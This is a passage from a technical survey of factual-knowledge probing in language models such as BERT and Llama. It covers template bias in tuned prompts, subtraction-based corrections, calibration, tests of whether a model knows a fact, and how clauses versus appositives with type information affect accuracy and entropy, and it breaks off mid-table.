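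Tuning minimizes the average of $-\ln P(\text{right answer})$ over the sample facts, and there is a way to lower this loss without using the subject. Imagine that a prompt could produce only one fixed distribution $q$ for a relation. If answer $o$ has frequency $f(o)$ in the sample, the average loss is

$$-\sum_o f(o)\ln q(o)$$

which is lowest when $q = f$. With three answers at frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, a uniform distribution has a loss of 1.10, while one that copies the frequencies has 0.90. Tuning therefore rewards a prompt for learning which answers are common, in addition to any help it gives the model in using the subject.

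Learning the common answers helps on LAMA because answers occur with similar frequency in LAMA and the tuning data, even though the two share no facts. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer in the tuning data scores 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. It learns, for example, that organizations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA.

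Tuned prompts exploit patterns in each relation's answers. OptiPrompt got some LAMA answers right even with a network that had random weights and therefore contained no facts, mostly by producing each relation's most common answer. AutoPrompt failed with the random network, but with the pretrained BERT, its prompt for "position held" produced "bishop" for every subject.

Xu and colleagues measured what the templates can achieve alone. They ran the subject-free query once for each relation and gave its top answer to every question:

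| Prompts | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.23% | 4.87% | 1.05% |
| Mined and paraphrased (LPAQA) | 6.36% | 5.89% | 1.70% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52% | 13.16% | 1.71% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47% | 17.55% | 1.72% |

These figures are for BERT-base. OptiPrompt's 16.47% is close to the 17.3% from always giving the most common answer in the tuning data, so tuning has built most of that strategy into the prompt. The strategy still works on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from the subject's name, because the answers there are still unevenly distributed. It is nearly useless on WIKI-UNI, where no answer is common.

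The imbalance in the tuning data seems to be one cause of the bias. Wang and colleagues worked with P-tuning, which also learns vectors in place of words. They cut the two most common answers in each relation's tuning data down to the frequency of the third. This made the subject-free distribution over the top ten answers more even, equivalent to about 6.8 equally likely answers instead of 5.8. Accuracy on LAMA fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.8%. Manual prompts remained more even, at about 8.0. But tuning doesn't raise the bias in every model. With RoBERTa-large, Xu and colleagues found almost the same divergence for manual and tuned prompts, between 0.55 and 0.58.

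Bias explains only part of the improvement from tuning. Zhong and colleagues split the LAMA facts into 10,546 easy ones and 23,493 hard ones. A fact was easy if at least one of three classifiers could predict it from the tuning data without BERT's pretrained knowledge. Compared with manual prompts, OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. AutoPrompt reached 68.2% and 26.7%, so nearly all of its advantage was on easy facts. Some hard facts may still follow patterns that the three classifiers missed. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey, suggests that some optimized prompts may also do better because they resemble the model's training text more closely.

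### Subtracting the template's contribution

Xu and colleagues correct for the bias without retraining the model. They run it once with the subject $x$ and once without, each time taking the vector at the answer's blank just before the output layer. They subtract the subject-free vector $h_\varnothing$ from the ordinary one, $h_x$, and compute the logits from the difference.

The output layer computes a word's logit by multiplying the vector at the blank by that word's own vector, $e_w$. Multiplication distributes over subtraction, so subtracting the vectors has the same effect as subtracting the logits:

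$$e_w\cdot(h_x-h_\varnothing) = e_w\cdot h_x - e_w\cdot h_\varnothing$$

(BERT also adds a fixed number to each word's logit. This number cancels when logits are subtracted, but it may remain when vectors are.) A logit equals the log probability plus a constant that is the same for every word. The difference is therefore

$$\ln P(w\mid x,t) - \ln P(w\mid t) + \text{constant}$$

where $t$ is the template. After the softmax, each word's corrected probability is proportional to $P(w\mid x,t)/P(w\mid t)$, the factor by which the subject raised or lowered its probability. This is the log version of the confidence score that compares an answer with and without the subject, applied to every candidate instead of only the top one.

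Here is an illustration with invented numbers and only three candidates. The subject is "Albanians":

| Answer | Without subject | With subject | Ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.077 |
| Muslim | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7.00 | 0.808 |
| Hindu | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.115 |

Before the correction, the top answer is "Christian" at 60%. But adding the subject makes "Christian" less probable and "Muslim" seven times more probable, so the corrected answer is "Muslim" at 81%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the correction changed BERT-base's real answer for Albanians in the same way, and it also changed the answer for both hockey players to "goaltender".

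### Accuracy and calibration after the correction

The correction helps on balanced data and hurts on unbalanced data. These are the accuracies for BERT-base, with candidates of the right type:

| Prompts | WIKI-UNI | LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20.0% → 24.2% | 37.1% → 32.4% |
| LPAQA | 19.7% → 24.3% | 38.1% → 31.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 20.6% → 24.7% | 43.9% → 33.4% |
| OptiPrompt | 23.1% → 25.7% | 49.7% → 34.1% |

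The pattern was the same for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Llama 2 7B, a causal model, gained 4.4 points on WIKI-UNI with manual prompts and lost 3.5 on LAMA. The correction also removed most of the differences between prompts. OptiPrompt's lead over manual prompts on LAMA fell from 12.6 points to 1.7 in BERT-base, though it still led by 6.4 in BERT-large.

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses on LAMA to the correction removing inflated accuracy. With both kinds of tuned prompt, up to about 90% of the errors that the correction introduced were on facts whose answers the model had already favored from the template alone. They also removed from the test every fact whose answer was among the model's top $k$ predictions from the template alone. As $k$ rose to 32, the correction began to improve accuracy on LAMA, with the gain reaching 10.8 points for LPAQA.

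That second test is weaker support for the correction than it appears, because it removes the template's favored answers from the answer key. Every favored answer is then wrong, so a method that penalizes them is bound to look better. The test shows that BERT had some information about the subjects that the template's preferences concealed, but not that the correction would improve answers to a natural mix of questions.

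None of these results shows whether the corrected probabilities are better calibrated. Xu and colleagues judge their method by accuracy, and no calibration errors are reported for the training methods described below either. The correction could improve or worsen calibration, since it can raise or lower confidence. In the invented example, confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.81 as the top answer changed. But if a subject raised the probability of "Christian" only from 0.90 to 0.94 and lowered the other two answers to 0.03 each, the corrected confidence in "Christian" would be 0.47. Measuring calibration before and after the correction, on both LAMA and WIKI-UNI, would be a simple extension of the existing experiments.

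### Removing the bias during training

Wang and colleagues' method, MeCoD, adds two goals to prompt tuning. The first is to raise the entropy of the distribution over plausible answers when the prompt has no subject. A small classifier picks these answers from the 300 most probable words. The second is to move the vector at the blank in the full prompt towards the right answer's vector and away from those of the favored wrong answers.

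With BERT-base and P-tuning, MeCoD raised accuracy on LAMA from 49.4% to 50.4%. It also made the subject-free distribution more even, from the equivalent of about 5.8 equally likely answers to 8.5. Without the entropy objective, the distribution hardly changed (6.1 answers), but accuracy still reached 50.3%. So most of the small accuracy gain doesn't depend on making the template neutral.

Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, use a similar entropy goal but train adapters (small extra layers inside the model) and keep the template in ordinary English. They also train on versions of each prompt that begin with "It is true that" and "It is false that". They measure bias as the share of facts that the subject-free query gets right. In BERT-large, adapter training alone raised this share from 4.2% to 12.8%, while UniArk lowered it to 0.04%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall,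 was 32.1 either way on LAMA's own templates. On new wordings from ParaTrex, a set of paraphrases, F1 rose from 24.7 to 28.0. Most of that gain came from the true-and-false versions, since the entropy goal alone raised F1 to only 25.3.

It may seem odd that these methods keep their accuracy on LAMA while subtraction loses so much. Yang and colleagues conclude that the template no longer influences the answers. Training may instead have taught the model to give an even distribution when the subject is a mask but still favor common answers when it is a name. The subject-free query would then no longer detect the bias. Accuracy on balanced data is a better check, and Wang and colleagues report improvements on WIKI-UNI. Another check would be to query the trained model with invented names, which aren't masks but contain little information about the answer.

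### Comparing likelihoods under two conditions

A different kind of contrast keeps the whole claim, including its subject, and changes what comes before it. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey and colleagues give a causal model a description of factual statements and measure how likely it then is to produce the claim $y$. They repeat this with a description of non-factual statements and compute

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma\!\left(\ln q(y\mid\text{factual}) - \ln q(y\mid\text{non-factual}) + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

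Here $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. In practice, they divide the log-likelihoods by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of descriptions.

A rare name or clumsy wording should lower both likelihoods by similar amounts and so largely cancel. The paper proves a version of this. If the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and $\pi$ is right, the calibration error (here a root mean square) is at most

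$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $s=1$, the limit is 0.35 for uncorrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9.

Across eight languages, the contrast had an average expected calibration error of 0.115, the lowest of the methods tested, and an AUC of 0.69. Either likelihood alone had a calibration error of about 0.29 and an AUC of 0.60 to 0.63. In English, however, the contrast had a calibration error of 0.158, worse than maximum sequence probability, though it discriminated much better, with an AUC of 0.78. The experiments covered only causal models. Someone could try the same contrast with pseudo-log-likelihoods from BERT, but the proof would apply only if BERT's errors under the two descriptions were also strongly correlated.

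### When the template's preference is good evidence

The measures of template bias treat a uniform distribution as ideal, but a perfectly informed model wouldn't produce one. If the name is hidden, the best available prediction is the average over the people or things that the sentence might be about:

$$P(o\mid t) = \sum_s P(s\mid t)\,P(o\mid s,t)$$

If most of them have the same answer, that answer should have a high probability. A preference among answers before any information about the subject is a prior, and combining a prior with evidence is how Bayes' rule works:

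$$P(o\mid s,t) \propto P(o\mid t)\,P(s\mid o,t)$$

Dividing by $P(o\mid t)$, as the subtraction method does, leaves only the evidence from the subject. This gives the right probabilities if all answers are equally common, as in WIKI-UNI, and the model's predictions with and without the subject are consistent with each other. When some answers are more common than others, it discards useful information.

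The loss is greatest when the subject carries little information about the answer. Suppose the religion template again gives 0.90 for "Christian", 0.05 for "Muslim" and 0.05 for "Hindu", and an uninformative name changes these to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The ratios are 0.98, 1.4 and 1, so the corrected answer is "Muslim" at 41%, because its probability rose by two percentage points. If nine in ten of the people in question are Christian, the original answer was the better guess and its confidence was about right.

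One remedy is to replace the template's prior instead of deleting it. If $f(o)$ is how often each answer is right among the questions that users will ask, the corrected probability becomes proportional to

$$f(o)\,\frac{P(o\mid s,t)}{P(o\mid t)}$$

With frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, the top answer for the uninformative name is "Christian" again, at 53%, while the top answer for "Albanians" is still "Muslim", at 81%. Subtraction alone is the special case where all the frequencies are equal.

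Srey and colleagues tested how much the right prior helps on their true-or-false task by varying the share of false claims from 10% to 90%. When they assumed an even split throughout, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. When they used the correct share, it fell to as little as 0.04. The AUC didn't change, because the prior adds the same amount to every claim's log odds. But a prior over the answers at a blank varies by answer, so it can change both the top answer and the ranking of answers by confidence.

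The usefulness of a prior depends on the relation. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scored 0.2% on one-to-one relations such as capitals and 23.2% on many-to-one relations such as birthplaces. A preference for English can help a model predict which language someone used, but preferring Paris is almost useless for naming capitals.

A prior that matches a test set can still be wrong about the world. For example, LAMA has a disproportionate number of facts about Antarctica, and with the AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt templates, BERT-base predicts that Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in Antarctica.

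## Measuring uncertainty on facts the model knows

High entropy at a blank can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but the wording fails to elicit it. If a new template lowers the entropy on a fact the model never learned, it has only concentrated probability on a guess. On a fact the model did learn, better wording should also raise the probability of the right answer. Researchers studying wording therefore sometimes measure uncertainty only on facts the model knows, which they must first identify with a test.

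Even recent causal models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original passage up to the answer, and known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%.

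*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors in 16 open models. The first token also makes the answer easier to guess, since few cities begin with "Flor". LAMA's answers are single tokens, so supplying the first token would give the whole answer.

### Five tests of knowing

Suppose that Anna Keller, an invented chemist, was born in Basel. A masked model gives these probabilities under three templates:

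| Template | Rank of Basel | Basel | Vienna | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Anna Keller was born in ____." | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| B. "Anna Keller is a native of ____." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C. "Anna Keller's life began in ____." | 14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Whether the model knows her birthplace depends on the test:

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Right answer first under one template | Known with B, unknown with A or C |
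| Right answer in the top ten under one template | Known with A or B, unknown with C |
| Right answer first under any template | Known |
| Right answer first under all templates | Unknown |
| Right answer preferred to a distractor | Against Geneva, known with all three; against Vienna, known only with B |

The usual LAMA test of whether a model knows a fact is whether it ranks the right answer first under one template, and the result depends heavily on the template. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of … is …" with a template that used the term "governmental seat", BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80%, but Llama 2 showed no such drop.

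The top-ten rule comes from *Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024), which used it to study how added type information changes entropy. The rule keeps facts whose right answer narrowly loses to another word, so the set includes cases in which the model is uncertain. Ten random words from a vocabulary of 30,000 would include the right one only 0.03% of the time. But the rule is a weak test of knowledge when a template has few plausible answers. There are only seven continents, so a model that recognizes that the blank needs a continent could pass for every place. A stricter version could also require the right answer to rank higher when the prompt includes the subject than when it doesn't.

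Comparing the right answer with distractors avoids penalizing the model for preferring another valid answer, provided the list leaves such answers out. *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (2022) gives this as one reason for scoring a true fact against false ones. The other is that rankings over the whole vocabulary favor frequent words. However, the distractors determine how hard the test is, and guessing succeeds more often. Random choice gets 4.7% of BEAR's questions right, and BERT-base gets 18.4%. If BERT-base knew a share $k$ of the facts and guessed evenly on the rest, then

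$$k + 0.047(1-k) = 0.184$$

which gives $k = 0.144$. About a fifth of its right answers would then be lucky.

### How much the test changes the count

Zhao and colleagues compared three levels of coverage on MyriadLAMA, which averages about 263 prompts per fact. "Average" is the accuracy of a typical prompt, "best template" uses the most accurate template for each relation, and "any prompt" counts a fact if the model answers at least one of its prompts correctly.

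| Model | Average | Best template | Any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 42.5% | 62.1% |
| BERT-large | 11.0% | 44.5% | 65.6% |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, four solved examples | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

With whole-word masking, about 3,400 of the 24,643 subject-relation pairs would count as known under a typical prompt, and about 16,400 would if a correct answer to any prompt were enough. Average entropy over the smaller set describes mostly easy facts, while the average over the larger set includes many facts that the model usually gets wrong.

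The 45.0% figure is a little high because it uses both the best template for each relation and whichever of the subject's names works best for each fact. Choosing only the template gives 37.0%.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how many facts pass under every prompt, but their results imply that at most about 37 do. A fact that passes under all templates must also pass under the worst one for its relation, and accuracy with the worst templates is only 0.15%. Some of the templates are awkward, so this low figure reflects the strictness of the test more than BERT's knowledge. Calderon and colleagues also require success every time, but on only four questions. Adding wordings can only shrink the set of facts that pass under all of them and enlarge the set that pass under at least one.

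### Guesses that pass the test

The any-prompt test gives a model many chances to be right by luck. If each of $t$ prompts produces an independent guess with a probability $g$ of being right, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-g)^t$$

A model that guessed at random among 100 cities for each of 263 prompts would have a 93% chance of naming the correct city at least once. Real prompts aren't independent, because paraphrases often lead to the same answer. But with whole-word masking, two prompts for the same fact gave the same answer only 15% of the time, so a fact's prompts can produce many different answers. If one template tends to produce Paris and another London, the birthplaces of people born in either city can count as known even if the model knows nothing about those people.

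One way to estimate how often facts pass by luck is to swap the answers among subjects and count how many of the resulting false facts pass the same test. If 30% did, the 66.4% coverage would correspond to about 52% known facts, since $(0.664-0.30)/(1-0.30)=0.52$. Another option is to require several right answers, which in the example with 100 cities lowers the chance of a lucky pass from 93% to about 13% if at least five are required.

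Choosing the best template for a whole relation leaves less room for luck, because the same template has to work for hundreds of facts. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ questions right, the best guesser's expected accuracy is

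$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left(F(k)^t-F(k-1)^t\right)$$

On 100 questions with two options each, a single random guesser is expected to score 50%, but the best of ten is expected to score 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts per task with six causal models. Of the 255 best results that beat ordinary chance, 56 (22%) didn't beat the expected score of the best of multiple random guessers.

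The same formula can estimate how much of the 37.0% for whole-word masking could be luck. A relation in MyriadLAMA has about 600 facts and 100 templates. If every template had the same true accuracy of 14.5%, the average in that comparison, the best would score about 18% by luck. Most of the best template's lead over the average therefore reflects real differences between templates, though one such difference is how well the answers favored by a template's wording match the correct answers.

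A model may complete a fact correctly many times without having stored it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known because GPT-2 XL, a causal model, completed them correctly. Of these answers, 510 probably relied on shortcuts, such as guessing a person's country from their name. Another check found 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorized, because few people view the relevant Wikipedia pages.

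Saynova and colleagues treated an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three under at least five paraphrases, and as guesswork if it appeared under only one. When they put invented subjects into the templates, GPT-2 XL still gave confident answers, and the team collected 8,352 examples that matched a known shortcut. A model can therefore answer consistently because it uses the same shortcut each time. After removing likely shortcuts and little-known subjects, they kept 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. The filters were deliberately strict, so these counts don't estimate how much the models know.

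Known-fact sets may also contain too few obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that the most capable models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two was often more than 25 percentage points. A set chosen by successful recall will therefore leave out many rare facts that the model has stored.

### Asking in the opposite direction

A model that has stored a country's capital should also be able to name the country when given the capital. Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, tested this by feeding a model's own answer back to it. If the model completes "The capital of Malta is ____" with "Berlin", the next prompt is "The capital of ____ is Berlin". The model is coherent if it answers "Malta", although both answers are wrong. The team ran the test in both directions on LAMA facts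 whose subject and object are single tokens:

| Relations | Facts | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 232 | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Many-to-one | 633 | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Many-to-many | 2,054 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Average over relations | 2,919 | 10.8% | 10.1% |

BERT-base does well on capitals. For example, it completes "Edmonton is the capital of ____" with "Alberta" and then names Edmonton as the capital of Alberta. BERT-large completes "Lille is the capital of ____" with "France" but then names Lyon as the capital of France. Averaged over relations, BERT-base's predictions were correct at every step for only 4.3% of facts, so coherence alone is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact.

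Part of the low score comes from the prompts. BERT-base places Munich in Bavaria, but it completes "____ is located in Bavaria" with "it", which is grammatical. In many-to-one relations such as birthplace, a prompt may also have thousands of correct answers. Youssef and colleagues excluded the other correct answers listed in LAMA, but those lists are incomplete. Coherence also varied with wording, and BERT-base's average ranged from 3.7% with the worst paraphrase of each relation to 19.3% with the best.

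For one-to-one relations, correct answers in both directions are good additional evidence that the model has stored the link between the two names. A wrong answer to the reverse question is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that causal models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but were no worse at recognizing the right answer when the questions were multiple-choice.

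### Selecting facts with one wording

Choosing known facts with one wording gives that wording an advantage in later comparisons. Suppose two templates are equally good, and each puts the right answer in the top ten for 600 of 1,000 facts:

| | A succeeds | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| B succeeds | 500 | 100 |
| B fails | 100 | 300 |

If template A is used to select the known facts, A succeeds on all 600 and template B on only 500 (83%). If B is used instead, the result is reversed. The selected set includes facts on which the template used for selection happened to do well, and that luck doesn't carry over to the other template.

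Linzbach and colleagues selected their facts with the same plain prompt they used as the baseline for entropy. This probably favors the plain prompt, because the right answer is more likely to rank high where that prompt works well. If a richer prompt lowers entropy on these facts, it does so despite this bias, but if it raises entropy, part of the increase may come from how the facts were selected.

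Before comparing templates A and B, researchers should select the facts with a third template, C, that isn't a close paraphrase of either. In MyriadLAMA, BERT-base gave the same answer to both prompts in 29% of pairs whose templates came from the same handwritten original, but in only 11% of pairs from different originals. Selecting facts with a near copy of A would therefore favor A, though less than selecting them with A itself.

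Comparisons between models also need a common set of facts. On average, BERT models shared only about 69% of the facts they got right, so testing each model on the facts it knows would partly mean testing the models on different questions. Researchers can instead use the facts that all the models know, although these will be easier than the full set that any one model knows.

Keeping only the facts for which the model ranks the right answer first also makes the set unsuitable for testing whether confidence predicts correctness. Every remaining answer is right under the template used for selection, so there are no wrong answers whose confidence could be compared with that of the right ones.

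### Low entropy on a wrong answer

A fact can pass the top-ten test while the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose two wordings give these probabilities for Anna Keller's birthplace:

| Wording | Basel (right) | Vienna | Zurich | Geneva | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.62 bits |

With the second wording, entropy falls by more than two thirds, but the probability of the right answer, Basel, also falls, from 0.25 to 0.05. Basel still ranks second, so the fact remains in the known set. Judged by average entropy alone, the second wording would look better. This matters in practice because BERT is very overconfident.

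Studies should therefore report accuracy and the probability of the right answer alongside entropy. That probability can be converted to surprisal, $-\log_2 P(\text{right answer})$, which is measured in bits, like entropy. In the example, surprisal rises from 2.00 to 4.32 bits while entropy falls from 2.00 to 0.62. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the answers, average surprisal over an unselected set of facts would equal average entropy. Selecting only facts whose right answer ranks in the top ten under the same wording would make average surprisal lower than average entropy. If average surprisal is well above average entropy on such a set, the model is concentrating its probability on wrong answers.

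These measures still can't identify the source of an error. Linzbach and colleagues point out that a model may have retrieved the wrong answer or learned a falsehood from its training text, which for BERT included thousands of unpublished books. To tell the two apart, they suggest testing models trained only on factually correct text.

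## How sentence structure and type information change uncertainty

Adding "which is a country" to a prompt about capitals gives the model information about the answer and adds a clause to the sentence. If entropy then falls, either change could be responsible. Linzbach and colleagues built a test called CONPARE-LAMA to separate the two. It covers 60 LAMA relations, with 41 from T-REx, 3 from Google-RE and 16 from ConceptNet. They ran it on the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and LUKE, which extends RoBERTa with special handling of names. To keep the comparison even, they gave LUKE plain text without the markers that normally indicate where names begin and end.

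### Seven prompts from one fact

The added information is always a type. A domain type describes the subject, and a range type describes the answer. Each can go in a clause or in an appositive, a noun phrase placed directly beside the name it describes. This gives seven prompts for each fact, with the added words in bold here:

| Added type | Clause | Appositive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris is the capital of ____. | (the same prompt) |
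| Domain | Paris **is a city and** is the capital of ____. | **The city** Paris is the capital of ____. |
| Range | Paris is the capital of ____, **which is a country**. | Paris is the capital of **the country** ____. |
| Both | Paris **is a city and** is the capital of ____, **which is a country**. | **The city** Paris is the capital of **the country** ____. |

The range appositives in this table follow the pattern of the paper's example "The city Paris".

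All seven prompts use the same words for the relation. LAMA's original templates vary too much in structure to allow this, so the team rewrote them in a uniform style. For example, "X is a ____ by profession" became "X has occupation ____".

The types come mostly from Wikidata, which lists the kinds of things that can be the subject or object of each relation. For "capital", the permitted subjects include areas, geographic regions and fictional planets. A T-REx relation has on average 11.6 subject types (domain types) and 7.7 object types (range types). If every domain type is paired with every range type, a typical fact has about 218 prompts. That makes 6.4 million prompts for the 29,523 T-REx facts, close to the 7 million in the paper. The full test has about 34 million prompts, 26 million of them from ConceptNet.

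### Two ways to choose the type

The results depend on which of the many available types goes into the prompt. Linzbach and colleagues chose types in two ways. In quality completion, they used the type that gives the right answer its highest probability. In confidence completion, they used the type that gives any word, right or wrong, the highest probability. Their accuracy results use quality completion, and for prompts with both types, they reused the types chosen for the prompts with one.

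Quality completion needs the answer key, so it can make a model look knowledgeable when it isn't. Imagine a model that ignores the subject completely, and a relation for which France and Japan are each right half the time:

| Added type | France | Japan | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| European country | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| Asian country | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |

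Quality completion picks "European country" whenever the answer is France and "Asian country" whenever it is Japan. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100% and entropy falls, although the model still contains no information about any subject. Confidence completion does not favor either type, because both give a top probability of 0.8. Accuracy stays at 50%, but entropy falls by the same amount.

Even types that reveal nothing about the answer can seem to help if the rule picks the best of several. For example, if each type shifts the log probability of the right answer by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of eight raises the log probability by 0.71 on average, which roughly doubles the probability.

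The plain prompt doesn't have this advantage because it has only one version. Clauses and appositives draw on the same lists of types, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the plain prompt. Dates of birth have only one range type, which leaves no choice of type, but they make a poor control because all three models predict fewer than 1% of them correctly when given range information.

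Neither rule checks whether the type it chooses is correct. Quality completion would choose "fictional city" for a real capital if that type raised the probability of the right answer. Cao and colleagues found a related problem with supporting passages, which helped mainly when the model could reconstruct the hidden answer from them.

### Accuracy with clauses and appositives

These are the shares of T-REx facts for which the right answer ranked first:

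| Model | Plain | Domain, clause | Domain, appositive | Range, clause | Range, appositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27.9% | 33.6% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa | 20.7% | 28.6% | 26.9% | 34.0% | 25.7% |
| LUKE | 23.2% | 29.8% | 27.9% | 34.8% | 23.4% |

For every model, prompts do better when they give type information in a clause rather than an appositive. The difference is less than 2 points for domain information and 8 to 11 points for range information. Appositives still do better than the plain prompt in five of the six cases. In the sixth, BERT with a range appositive, they do 1.6 points worse.

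The small lead for domain clauses reverses for RoBERTa and LUKE on one-to-one relations. RoBERTa gets 61.0% of these right with a domain appositive and 52.4% with a domain clause. These relations cover only 651 facts, so they hardly affect the totals. With range information, the gap between clauses and appositives is widest for many-to-many relations. BERT gets 34.9% of those right with a range clause and 18.7% with a range appositive, compared with 25.2% for the plain prompt. On one-to-one relations, BERT's accuracy with the two range prompts differs by less than two percentage points.

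Adding type information may improve on the plain prompt partly because the uniform templates are weaker than LAMA's originals. On one-to-one facts, BERT's accuracy is 44% with the new plain prompt, 64% with a domain clause and 62% with a range clause. With LAMA's own wording and no type information, it was about 65%. The comparison is rough because CONPARE-LAMA keeps only facts whose answer is a single token in all three models' vocabularies, which removes 286 of LAMA's 937 one-to-one facts. Still, for capitals, the added type information may do little more than compensate for a worse template.

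On ConceptNet, range appositives fail almost completely:

| Model | Plain | Range, clause | Range, appositive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| LUKE | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

Grammar may be part of the reason. Some answers are adjectives, such as "complicated" in "The world can be described as ____", and putting a noun like "the property" before the blank makes an adjective a poor fit. Domain appositives don't change the words next to the blank, and on ConceptNet they raise accuracy for all three models.

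Results on Google-RE are closer to those on T-REx. Range clauses do best for all three models, at 12% to 14%, and range appositives trail them by about one point. Domain information is less reliable on Google-RE, since RoBERTa does slightly worse with it than with the plain prompt, whichever syntax is used.

### Facts lost when the wording changes

Higher accuracy can hide many changed answers, because a new wording can gain some facts while losing others. Linzbach and colleagues therefore took the T-REx facts that each model got right with the plain prompt and counted how many it still got right with type information:

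| Share of these facts still right | BERT | RoBERTa | LUKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all three clausal prompts | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| With all three appositive prompts | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| With both types in clauses | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| With both types in appositives | 58% | 62% | 62% |

RoBERTa got 6,105 facts right with the plain prompt. It still got 4,891 of these right in every clausal prompt and 3,281 in every appositive prompt. The types used were those most favorable to the right answer, so someone who had to choose types without knowing the right answer would probably lose more correct answers.

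RoBERTa answered only 407 of its 6,105 facts (7%) incorrectly in all three appositive prompts, but it answered 46% incorrectly in at least one. In all three clausal prompts, it answered 194 incorrectly. Linzbach and colleagues describe the appositive count as twice the clausal count, which is true of RoBERTa and LUKE, but BERT's counts are closer, at 476 appositive and 368 clausal.

They also tested whether models could use both types of information together. They set lower and upper limits on accuracy using two prompts with one type each. The lower limit uses the answer with the higher confidence, and the upper limit uses the top answer from the prompt that gives the right answer more probability. Suppose the right answer is France. The domain prompt gives France 0.5 and Italy 0.2, and the range prompt gives Italy 0.6 and France 0.3. The lower limit uses Italy, and the upper limit uses France.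 When one prompt contains both types, a model that combines the information well should have an accuracy between the two limits.

RoBERTa reliably stayed above the lower limit with clauses. Neither clauses nor appositives kept all three models above it, and appositive prompts fell below it more often. Linzbach and colleagues state on their conference poster that no syntax guarantees that a model will combine information efficiently. Their method of choosing types may have contributed, because it did not optimize the domain and range types as a pair, and two types that each work well alone may not work well together.

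### Entropy on known facts

The entropy test used only T-REx facts whose correct answer was among the model's top ten with the plain prompt, a rule that probably favors that prompt. The team expected added information to lower entropy. Average entropy fell as they added information with quality completion and clauses, including when they added both types, but it rose with appositives under both selection rules.

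The rise in entropy with appositives is more convincing than the fall with clauses. Entropy rose with appositives even though confidence completion picks the type with the highest top probability, which usually means low entropy. With clauses, quality completion selects for lower entropy whenever the right answer already ranks first. When a wrong answer ranks first, quality completion can raise entropy instead. For example, if it moves the probabilities of a wrong and a right answer from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

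Linzbach and colleagues plot the averages but describe only their direction in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They call the measure "binary entropy", which usually means the entropy of a choice between two outcomes and cannot exceed 1 bit. But they explain that an entropy of 3 means the model has narrowed its answer to 8 words, so they mean ordinary entropy in bits.

They also don't specify which words the entropy covers. This matters most for range information. Suppose a birthplace prompt gives two cities 0.25 each and four years 0.125 each, and adding "which is a city" removes the years:

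| Prompt | Each city | Each year | Entropy over all six words | Entropy over the two cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.5 bits | 1 bit |
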